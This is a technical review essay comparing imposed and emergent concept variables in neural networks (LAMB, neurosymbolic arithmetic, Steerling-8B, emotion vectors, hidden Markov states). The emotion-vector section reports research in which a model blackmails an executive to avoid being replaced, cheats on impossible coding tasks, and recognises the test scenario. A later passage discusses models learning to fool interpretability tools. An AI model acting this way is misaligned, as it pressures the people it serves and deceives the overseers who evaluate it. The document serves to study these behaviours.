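The accuracy test compared where the agent ended up after 30 steps in the real environment and in the world model, with 10,000 runs of each. All the forms tested did equally well in the empty grid, but the discrete form did better when there was a wall or a door. With either continuous form, the world model rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap in the wall. With the dense form, it was also poor at predicting that the agent would pick up the key. The training data came from random walks, in which these events are uncommon.

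Then they varied the size of the world model. Above a certain size, the discrete and continuous forms were indistinguishable. The continuous representations evidently contained what the world model needed, but a small network had more trouble using it. In the terms of Xu and colleagues' theory, the discrete form gave a small network more usable information. The sizes weren't perfectly matched, because the discrete world model had an extra layer that turned codes into vectors, and the comparison counted only the hidden units after that layer. A small part of the advantage might come from the extra layer.

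Meyer and colleagues also gave world models the same codes in different formats. With four codes, for example, the third can appear as the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1, 0) or as a learned dense vector such as (0.3, −1.2). Both formats are equally discrete, since only four values can occur, but only the first is sparse and binary. They conclude that the benefit probably comes from the sparse, binary format rather than from discreteness itself. The argument for discrete codes in recurrent networks, that they round away errors, can't explain this difference because both formats allow only a finite set of values. Sparsity alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because the sparse continuous form also failed at the wall.

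Format therefore matters when a network's capacity is limited, because it affects how much the network can do. This is useful for agents in environments too complex for them to model fully, and Meyer and colleagues found that agents with discrete or sparse representations adapted faster when conditions changed. These benefits don't depend on what the codes mean, so naming them "key" and "door" would not change the world model's accuracy.

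### Twelve tokens that did worse than none

Agents built on language models often have to act on things they can't currently see. *LAMB* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) gives such an agent a structured belief made of continuous vectors. One "common" vector is meant to hold what the agent has established, and eight "delta" vectors are each meant to hold one hypothesis about the rest, with a weight for its probability. After every action, the system checks how well each hypothesis predicted the result, updates the vectors and recalculates the weights. The language model, Qwen3-8B, then receives the belief as 12 extra input tokens, four for the common vector and eight for the hypotheses.

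The designers have assigned roles to the vectors, but no individual number has a label. Training gives the roles some content by requiring the belief to predict facts taken from the simulator, such as where objects are. The probability of a set of facts y₁ to y_Q is

p(y₁, …, y_Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(y₁) × … × pᵢ(y_Q),

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and pᵢ is its prediction. For example, a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink. One hypothesis is certain of the cabinet, the other is certain of the sink, and each has a weight of 0.5. The probability that the mug is in both places is then 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0. If the system predicted each fact separately, it would give each location a probability of 0.5 and the impossible combination 0.25.

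Ding and colleagues retrained the agent with various parts removed and tested each version on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with a limit of 50 actions per task.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full belief | 95.5% | 13.9 |
| Without the common part | 93.5% | 15.4 |
| Without the hypotheses | 90.5% | 17.0 |
| Without training on simulator facts | 92.0% | 16.7 |
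| No belief tokens given to the language model | 82.0% | 19.1 |
| 12 unstructured tokens | 51.5% | 31.4 |

Ding and colleagues take as support for the structure the 44-point gap between the full version and an unstructured one with the same number of tokens and the same additional training losses. But the agent with no belief tokens completed 82.0% of the tasks, while the agent with 12 unstructured tokens completed 51.5%. A language model that gained nothing from those tokens could have learned to ignore them and scored about 82%. Something in the training must have gone wrong, so the 51.5% is a poor guide to what generic activations can do. One possible cause is that the settings suited only the structured version. Another is that learning signals passed back through just one step of interaction, which may give an unstructured memory too little guidance about what to keep.

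The 13.5-point gap between 82.0% and 95.5% is a better estimate of the belief's value, although it reflects the effect of having a memory at all as well as the effect of structuring it. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to tune an unstructured memory until the agent using it performed at least as well as the agent with no memory. Removing individual parts of the belief is more informative than the 51.5% result, but the effects are small. Removing the common part reduced the number of tasks solved by four out of 200, and removing the hypotheses reduced it by ten.

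The common part is also easy to read but barely needed. A linear probe on it could pick out an earlier observation from four candidates 98.4% of the time, even after eight further actions, but the agent retrained without the common part lost only two points.

Comparisons with other agents have similar problems. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that received its full history completed 62.5% of the tasks within 30 actions, while LAMB without its belief tokens, and so without any memory, completed 80.0%. The two agents must therefore differ in something besides memory, probably their training.

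### Digits passed to an exact algorithm

In ConceptLM and LAMB, the layers that receive the imposed variables learn during training how to use them, or whether to. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, send the variables to an ordinary computer program instead, which can't adapt to whatever the variables happen to contain. For a question such as "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?", which asks for the last three digits of the product, the system does the following:

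1. Llama 3.1 8B processes the question up to layer 17, where its hidden state for the latest token has 4,096 numbers.
2. A linear encoder converts these into a vector of 2,048 numbers that represents the digits of both operands and the type of problem.
3. The system reads each digit by finding the closest match among ten fixed digit vectors, and reads the problem type in the same way.
4. A Python function for that type of problem computes the answer exactly.
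5. A linear decoder turns the answer into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system averages this with the original hidden state, and the remaining layers produce the answer as text.

The vector in step 2 can hold several labelled digits at once because of an operation called binding, written ⊛. The number 842 is

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2,

where every word and digit stands for a fixed vector. Binding is circular convolution, which is easiest to see with a very simple label. Binding (1, 2, 3) with (0, 1, 0) rotates it to (3, 1, 2), and binding the result with (0, 0, 1) rotates it back. The actual labels are random vectors, so undoing the binding recovers a digit only approximately, which is why step 3 looks for the closest match.

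The digits add no information to the hidden state, because a linear encoder can only rearrange its input. The encoder's error rates were 0.49% for the ones digit, 1.2% for the tens and 0.57% for the hundreds. Dhanraj and Eliasmith infer from this success that the hidden state already represents the operands and the operation in separable form. By the definition of a recoding, whether the digits add anything depends on what the rest of the network can compute, and the results suggest that the rest of the network can do very little with them unaided.

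The main control was LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method, applied at the same layer with the same number of trainable parameters and the same averaging step. Another control was chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model work through the problem step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The encoder and decoder were not trained on addition or integer division.

| Problem | Unaided model | Step by step | LoRA | Symbolic system |
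|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Remainder of a square | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (untrained) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
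| Integer division (untrained) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

On the eight trained types, the symbolic system averaged 90.4%, compared with 30.8% for step-by-step prompting and 20.7% for LoRA. The paper's claim of "15.4 times more problems correctly solved" is an average of ratios, inflated by a few scores near zero. On XOR, for example, scores of 99.4% and 1.1% give a ratio of 90. Over all eight types, the system solved about 2.9 times as many problems as step-by-step prompting and 4.4 times as many as LoRA. These figures come from single runs, but the random seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

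The system preserved performance on the untrained types because it compares each question with the problem types it was trained on and leaves the hidden state unchanged if the closest match scores below 0.8. LoRA had no such check, and it reduced accuracy on addition from 100% to 46.5%.

The controls were less equal than the parameter counts suggest. The encoder and decoder trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) before a final epoch of fine-tuning, while LoRA had one epoch in total. The encoder also learned from the correct digits and problem types, which LoRA never received. The largest difference is that LoRA had no program that could do the arithmetic, while the encoder and decoder did. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding an exact algorithm, but it can't show how much naming the digits would help without one.

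But the Python function works only if the encoder labels the digits correctly. Suppose the encoder consistently reported 3 as 4 and 4 as 3. A trained classifier could learn to undo the swap, as the final layers in the random-concept experiments did with meaningless scores. The Python function would compute 14 × 2 when the question was 13 × 2, and return 28. It also receives only the chosen digits and the problem type, so any other information in the encoder's vector is lost. Calling the function is a mild case of the outside-routine exception to the data-processing inequality. The function adds no facts about the question, but it does a calculation that the model's own layers usually fail to do.

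The model can also reach an answer without the program, because half of the original hidden state continues through the network. This route contributes little to multiplication, where the unaided model was right 1.1% of the time and LoRA raised this only to 4.5%. Nearly all of the symbolic system's correct products must therefore depend on the digits. The evidence for this dependence is weaker for greatest common divisors, where the unaided model was already right 62.6% of the time. A direct test would be to change one digit before the Python function runs and check whether the written answer changes to match.

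The hidden state may not be the best place to get the digits. All the test questions follow fixed templates with the numbers written out, so a simple program could read them from the text without the encoder. Dhanraj and Eliasmith didn't include that comparison. Reading digits from the hidden state would be more useful if the numbers arose partway through a longer piece of reasoning, a case they leave for future work.

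## A language model built around named concepts: Steerling-8B

Dhanraj and Eliasmith named a few digits inside a finished language model, whereas Guide Labs trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with 33,732 named concepts next to its output. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and described the design in full that August, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. One line of algebra shows that the concept scores have no effect on the model's text in ordinary use. The concepts could still have shaped the network during training, and their vectors can steer it, so most of the useful evidence is about those two effects.

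### The concept module

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. Its 32 layers compute a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for each position. In an ordinary language model, a linear final layer would turn h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between:

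1. One small network gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a score between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts.
2. The module keeps the 32 highest named scores and the 128 highest unnamed ones. Guide Labs set these limits in mid-training, a stage of 150 billion tokens that followed the main 1.2 trillion.
3. Each concept has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The module multiplies each embedding by its score and adds up the results, which gives a named part k̂ and an unnamed part û.
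4. It computes the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. The final layer receives k̂ + û + ε.

Because the final layer is linear, a token's score is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

Only the named concepts are an imposed ontology, because Guide Labs fixed their list before training. Its annotation system, Atlas, used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages of training text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted a list of the words most typical of its passages. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier round, raters judged the word lists themselves incoherent in 17% of their ratings. The test compares names with training text, so it can't show what the model's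 own variables represent.

The labels apply to whole passages, but the module scores single tokens. The concept loss therefore combines the token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × …,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are its scores at the masked tokens of the passage. If there are two, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Training raises this number if the passage has the label and lowers it otherwise.

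Training combines the concept loss and the usual token-prediction loss with two losses that adjust only the unnamed part. A reconstruction loss trains this part to match what remains of h after subtracting the named part computed from the true labels. An independence loss discourages it from varying together with the named part.

### The sum equals the hidden state

Substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

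k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

Guide Labs acknowledges this in an appendix to the technical report. It also kept the residual, so the final layer of the finished model receives the same vector it would have received without the concept module. Deleting the module would therefore leave the unsteered model's token scores unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

In this example, the hidden state is h = (3, 1). The final layer scores the word "puppy" as twice the first number plus the second, and "invoice" as three times the second. The only named concept, "dogs", has a score of 0.5. In the middle column below, the embedding for "dogs" is (4, 0), which suits the label. In the last column it is an arbitrary vector, (2, 6). The concept share is the sum of the absolute values of the two concept contributions to "puppy", divided by the same sum for all three contributions.

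| | Suitable embedding | Arbitrary embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | (2, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Unnamed part | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Residual | (1, 0) | (2, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Scores for "puppy" and "invoice" | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Contributions to "puppy": named, unnamed, residual | 4, 1, 2 | 5, 1, 1 |
| Concept share | 71% | 86% |
| Scores without the residual | 5 and 3 | 6 and 12 |

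The output breaks down exactly in both columns, so this is no evidence that the concept means anything. The arbitrary embedding even has a higher concept share.

The effect of editing the concept depends on whether the residual is recomputed. Suppose someone sets "dogs" to zero with the suitable embedding. If the module recomputes the residual, it becomes (3, 0), the sum is still (3, 1), and nothing changes. If the person holds the residual at (1, 0), the score for "puppy" falls from 7 to 3, losing the 4 points credited to "dogs". With the arbitrary embedding and its residual held fixed, the score likewise falls by the 5 points credited to "dogs" there. When the residual is fixed, the edit subtracts a vector from h, which is possible in any language model.

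When the residual is kept, the named concepts are by definition a recoding of the hidden state h. In ordinary use, the finished model resembles the multitask network of Koh and colleagues, which uses a shared hidden state to predict the concepts and the answer separately.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that was a real bottleneck, because its final layer received only k̂ + û, with no direct path from h. Guide Labs later compared versions with and without a residual in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The one without a residual predicted text clearly worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, it reached about 31% accuracy, compared with 36% for the version with a residual and 25% for guessing. The company therefore kept the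 residual. After the release, it repeated its claim that the module forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, but the claim doesn't fit the released model.

### What training adds

The two embeddings differ in the last row of the table. Without the residual, the suitable embedding still favours "puppy", but the arbitrary one favours "invoice".

Training uses this difference by randomly dropping some of the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main stage and 30% afterwards. The final layer then receives something other than h, and the model predicts badly if the concept parts don't make up for what was dropped.

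Without such interruptions, little in training would make the embeddings meaningful. Raising a number in the "dogs" embedding would raise the named part and lower the residual by the same amount, so the token predictions would stay the same and training on them would not change the embedding. (This assumes that training accounts for both effects, as the formula implies.) The concept loss would not change the embedding either, because it depends only on the scores. If all the named embeddings were zero, the concept loss could be just as low, and the model would be an ordinary language model with a topic classifier attached.

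Guide Labs also used the true labels during training, much as Ye and Cui supplied correct topic flags. At first the module always computed the named part from the labels instead of its own scores. It used the labels half the time by the middle of the main stage and never by the end of mid-training. Using 1.5-billion-parameter models, Guide Labs compared stopping this reduction at half with continuing it to zero during the main stage. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each embedding favours match the concept's label. The average rating was about 3.7 when label use stopped at half and about 2.6 when it went to zero.

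Yet the two models predicted text equally well. The named embeddings lost much of their meaning without making predictions worse, as you'd expect if the network doesn't depend on that meaning. Training drops the named part at a rate of 10%, so the network is also trained to predict text without it.

The concept loss could matter more through its effect on the hidden state, h. It adjusts the layers that compute h, which encourages a hidden state from which thousands of topics are easy to read. Testing this would require probing h in matched models trained with and without the module. Ismail and colleagues instead compared the named and unnamed parts of one model, which had been trained to differ, and found that classifiers could detect the labelled concepts better from the named part.

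### How much of the output the concepts account for

At release, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token's score came from the concept module on text held out from training. The share was 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after the model was trained to follow instructions.

These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. If the named part contributes 6 to a token's score, the unnamed part 1 and the residual 1, the concept share is 87.5%. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions leaves the share unchanged, but most of the score would then no longer come from the imposed ontology. The measure also ignores signs, so a named contribution of 10 and an unnamed contribution of −10 both count towards the share, even though they cancel out.

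Guide Labs doesn't give separate percentages for the named and unnamed parts, but some details of the design suggest that the unnamed part is substantial. The reconstruction loss trains it to supply everything the labels leave out, which would be all of h if the named embeddings were zero. Each token can also use four times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. When Guide Labs compressed the unnamed embeddings in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, which restricts û to 256 independent directions in the hidden state, the concept share fell from about 90% to 80% and performance stayed the same. So the headline figure depends noticeably on how well the unnamed part can approximate h.

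Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. This is a fairer removal test than most, because the model was trained with some residual values missing. The small effect suggests that k̂ + û contains most of the information needed for those tasks. The version trained without a residual performed poorly, possibly because the residual matters more during training than afterwards. But the two tests used models of different sizes, so this explanation is only a guess.

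Removing the residual leaves all the unnamed concepts in place. To test the ontology, Guide Labs would have to remove the named part while holding the residual fixed, then compare the damage with the effect of removing an unnamed contribution of the same size.

Many of the unnamed concepts seem to be nameable even though nobody imposed names on them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels them after training, based on the tokens each embedding favours. One concept favours British spellings, another "you" in six languages, and another broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model, named concepts mostly fell around 0.35 to 0.45 and unnamed ones around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10, but that comparison is biased towards the unnamed concepts because their labels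 were written to fit their tokens.

### Steering with a concept's embedding

A user steers Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden state at every masked position in several of the later layers. The network can then process the change before it reaches the concept module. To suppress a concept, the user subtracts the embedding and lowers the scores of the tokens the concept makes more likely. Neither method relies on setting the concept's own score.

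*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a first test that steered the model towards 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. A language model judged the results. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report adds a comparison with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The comparison covers 72 randomly chosen concepts, and both scores run from 0 to 2. Their harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

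| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | none | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training | prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but it lowered quality considerably. Even after mid-training, steering's harmonic mean was slightly below that of prompting the earlier model.

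Less common concepts were a particular problem, and roughly a third of them never became active at any strength, meaning that adding a concept's own embedding didn't raise its score. The module detects a concept with one set of weights and represents it with another, and nothing in the sum forces the two to agree.

Guide Labs responded by training the model to be steered. In four short phases, it added a concept's embedding at tokens where the concept was present. It rewarded the model for scoring high on the concept and for giving high probability to the words most typical of the concept. A smaller experiment compared training with and without these phases. The phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. General performance hardly changed.

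These tests are good evidence that many embeddings have the content their labels describe. Like other interventions with supplied values, they are weak evidence about how the model writes without steering. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding vectors extracted after training. To show that the ontology makes steering easier, Guide Labs would have to compare the two methods on matched models.

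### Cost and interpretability as models grow

The scaling study asks whether a concept module makes a language model worse, and whether the answer changes with size. Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of four computing budgets per family, it trained several model sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and estimated the lowest prediction loss that the budget could buy. It then fitted the formula

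lowest loss = a × (compute)^α.

The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls as compute increases.

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The concept models improved faster with scale than the models without the module. If the module raised the loss by the same percentage at every scale, α would be the same with and without it. Guide Labs attributes the faster improvement to the fixed length of the concept list. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it burdens small models much more. This explanation is reasonable, and the results suggest that the loss penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but they don't establish the "small, fixed" penalty that Guide Labs claims.

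The compute range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's summary. The largest compute budget is about 17 times the smallest for the models without concepts and 31 times for those with them. Only Steerling-8B extends the range further, with about 250 times the largest budget for the other concept models. There is no model of the same size without concepts to compare it with, so the effect of concepts on loss at that scale is unknown. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted by the best fit to the smaller models.

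Comparisons with other companies' models don't fill this gap, because their data and training methods differ. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). Four other models of similar size, which used more compute, scored between 60.0% and 67.3%.

Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in both concept families. It predicted the values of these measures for Steerling-8B in two ways, from total compute alone and from the number of parameters and training tokens separately.

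| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept share | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Label alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

**Concept loss** measures disagreement with Atlas's labels. It is tiny mainly because almost every concept is absent from any passage. For a passage with ten labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0027. The 96.2% ROC-AUC that Guide Labs reports for detecting named concepts is better evidence that the scores follow the labels.

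**Independence loss** measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts vary together. It misses nonlinear relationships, and it falls if either part gets smaller. Guide Labs highlights that Steerling-8B's loss was lower than the prediction from compute. The loss was much higher than the other prediction, which came from a fit that explained more of the variation among the small models. After instruction training, it rose to 2.86.

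**Concept share** has the problems described above, and grows if the unnamed part becomes better at imitating h.

**Label alignment** is the judge's rating of how well an embedding's favoured tokens match its label. It is the most relevant of the four to the named ontology because it can detect a meaningless embedding. Most of training didn't reward it directly, though the later steering phases rewarded something close to it. It peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's main training stage and ended that stage at 3.73, so more training didn't always improve it.

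A model could do well on all four measures and still write the same text even if every concept score were wrong, because the residual would compensate for the errors.

### The objection on LessWrong

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of a tool used to inspect it. The risk is that the model learns to produce good readings on the tool while its real computation happens elsewhere. The author raises the objection tentatively, after reading the release announcement, and asks experts to comment.

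The objection is right about the concept loss, which accurate scores would satisfy even if every embedding were zero. But the label alignment and steering results show that the rest of the training makes many embeddings meaningful, and removing the residual shows that the two concept parts together contain much of what the model needs. In ordinary use, however, the objection is stronger than its author suggests, because the scores cancel out of the sum.

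Deliberate concealment is less of a concern here, because the labels describe the topics of a text and training doesn't reward the model for hiding that a passage is about dogs. This could change if developers start to reward or punish a model for the concepts it appears to use, which Guide Labs suggests as future work.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer. The exception is from Basu and colleagues, who tried and failed to correct medical answers through Steerling-8B's concepts. They didn't choose the concepts by name, so we can learn little about the labels from their result.

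A random-concept control would help more, but none of the seven design comparisons in the technical report includes one. Guide Labs could shuffle the labels among the training passages, so that "dogs" marks an arbitrary set of texts, and train a small model again. The concept share might well stay high, because the model would still have nearly 135,000 embeddings with which to approximate a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Label alignment and steering should get much worse. If prediction also got worse, that would mean the meaning of the named concepts had been helping the model learn. Removing the named part from the finished model would take less compute, and anyone with suitable hardware could do it because Guide Labs has released the weights.

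## What networks hold when no ontology is imposed

Guide Labs could name many of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts after training, although nobody had specified what they should represent. Imposing the variables a designer wants adds something only if ordinary training doesn't already produce them in a form people can use. In ordinarily trained networks, researchers have found good counterparts for some variables, including grammatical positions and emotion concepts, but have failed to find others, even in a network that solved its task perfectly.

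### An equation in place of the hidden states

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues test whether the vectors inside ordinary networks follow a particular symbolic format. The format pairs each item, called a filler, with a role that gives its position. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Without roles, adding the word vectors would give the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

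To pair a filler with a role, the format multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the grids for the two sentences are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

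The first column holds the subject and the second holds the object, so the order of the words now matters. The full formula is

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so no single number in the final vector has to stand for "subject". The binding operation that Dhanraj and Eliasmith used for digits is a special case of this formula. They imposed a format on Llama 3.1 8B from the same family that McCoy and colleagues look for in networks nobody has modified.

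The test has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as each item's position counted from both ends of a list.
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the vectors the network computes.
3. They give the formula's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the final output is entirely correct.

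The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy after the replacement was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and above 99% in the other 11. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain this, because a scheme that defines a letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 possible roles instead of 21 and did worse in every case.

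The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model solved arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in three ways. The researchers replaced its vectors for the problem text at all 25 layers, leaving unchanged only the vectors for wording shared by every prompt. On each of the six tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy.

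In the most successful cases, though, the equation relied on a parsing program written for each task to supply the roles. Such a program might determine, for example, that a certain letter is the second item in the list called x. Roles based only on word order needed no such program, and gave reasonably good results but not the best ones.

Editing part of a representation gives stronger evidence that the model uses this structure. Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one filler–role pair from the model's own vectors and add another. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 this way should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Another type of edit moves an adjective without changing the prompt. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should then respond as if the economists were the polite ones.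 These edits succeeded 98.0% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

GPT-OSS therefore distinguishes subjects from objects in a way that affects its output, although no designer required it to. A labelled variable for grammatical position would add little to the model's sensitivity to sentence structure, but it might make that sensitivity easier to inspect or adjust.

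### Emotion concepts and where they apply

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over those stories, starting from the 50th token. They then subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector specific to each one, and removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text. They do not claim that the model has subjective experience.

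To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more closely an emotion's natural activation had tracked the model's preferences, the more adding its vector shifted them, with a correlation of 0.85.

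Another test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it read that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail in one version of the scenario. The added or subtracted vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Change to the activations | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
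| none | 22% |
| add "desperate" | 72% |
| subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| add "calm" | 0% |
| subtract "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version often recognised the test and so rarely attempted blackmail. In separate coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the cheating rate rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly subtracted to about 70% when it was strongly added.

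Runs without steering also provide some evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activation before the model began its response. Six prompts are too few to measure the relationship precisely. The blackmail rate is also an imperfect measure of bad behaviour. Strong "anger" steering lowered it partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

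Even so, an ordinary language model evidently has directions that people can describe and that influence important decisions. Guide Labs wanted the concepts in Steerling-8B to have these properties, among other things.

The emotion vectors in Claude follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. A designer would more likely have specified one variable for the user's current emotion and another for the assistant's, each keeping its value until the emotion changed. In conversations, the model had one set of directions for the emotions of the person speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for those of the other person. It used the same directions for the user, the assistant and invented characters.

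Sofroniew and colleagues then searched specifically for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. It failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. This suggests that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The model may still be able to recover a character's emotion by attending to earlier text, but a user who wanted to display the assistant's current state would have no single vector to read.

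### Four states and an untrained network

In both of those studies, the researchers looked for categories taken from human grammar or psychology, and nobody could say exactly which variables the network should have. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, removed that uncertainty by generating the data from a process with four hidden states. At each step, the process produces one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. When it is in the first state, for example, it stays there 70% of the time.

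Abdullah X trained 15 small transformers to predict the next symbol, five for each of three difficulty levels. The levels differ in how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state. In the easy version, the first state produces the first symbol 78% of the time and the other states rarely do. In the hard version, the first state produces it 24% of the time, compared with 13% to 18% for the others. All 15 transformers predicted nearly as well as possible from the visible symbols.

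The next step was to look for the four states in the activations. A standard algorithm sorted the activations into four clusters, and labels from separate calibration sequences determined which state each cluster matched. Counting the moves from cluster to cluster on new sequences gave estimates of the transition odds. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true odds, where zero is a perfect match. "Shuffled" uses the recovered states in scrambled order, and "random" uses states chosen at random.

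| Difficulty | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, a network with random weights did almost as well as the trained one (second column), so the trained network's result is not clear evidence that it discovered the hidden states. The random network probably did well because even random weights give different symbols different activations, and the symbols in this version carry a lot of information about the states. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit from training. In the hard version, the trained network's clusters were no better than random ones.

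Interventions followed a similar pattern. Abdullah X replaced an activation with the average of one cluster and again measured the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the matching state.

| Difficulty | No change | Correct cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

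In the easy and medium versions, the effect depended on choosing the right cluster. In the hard version, the wrong cluster helped about as much as the right one, so the effect did not depend on the identity of the state.

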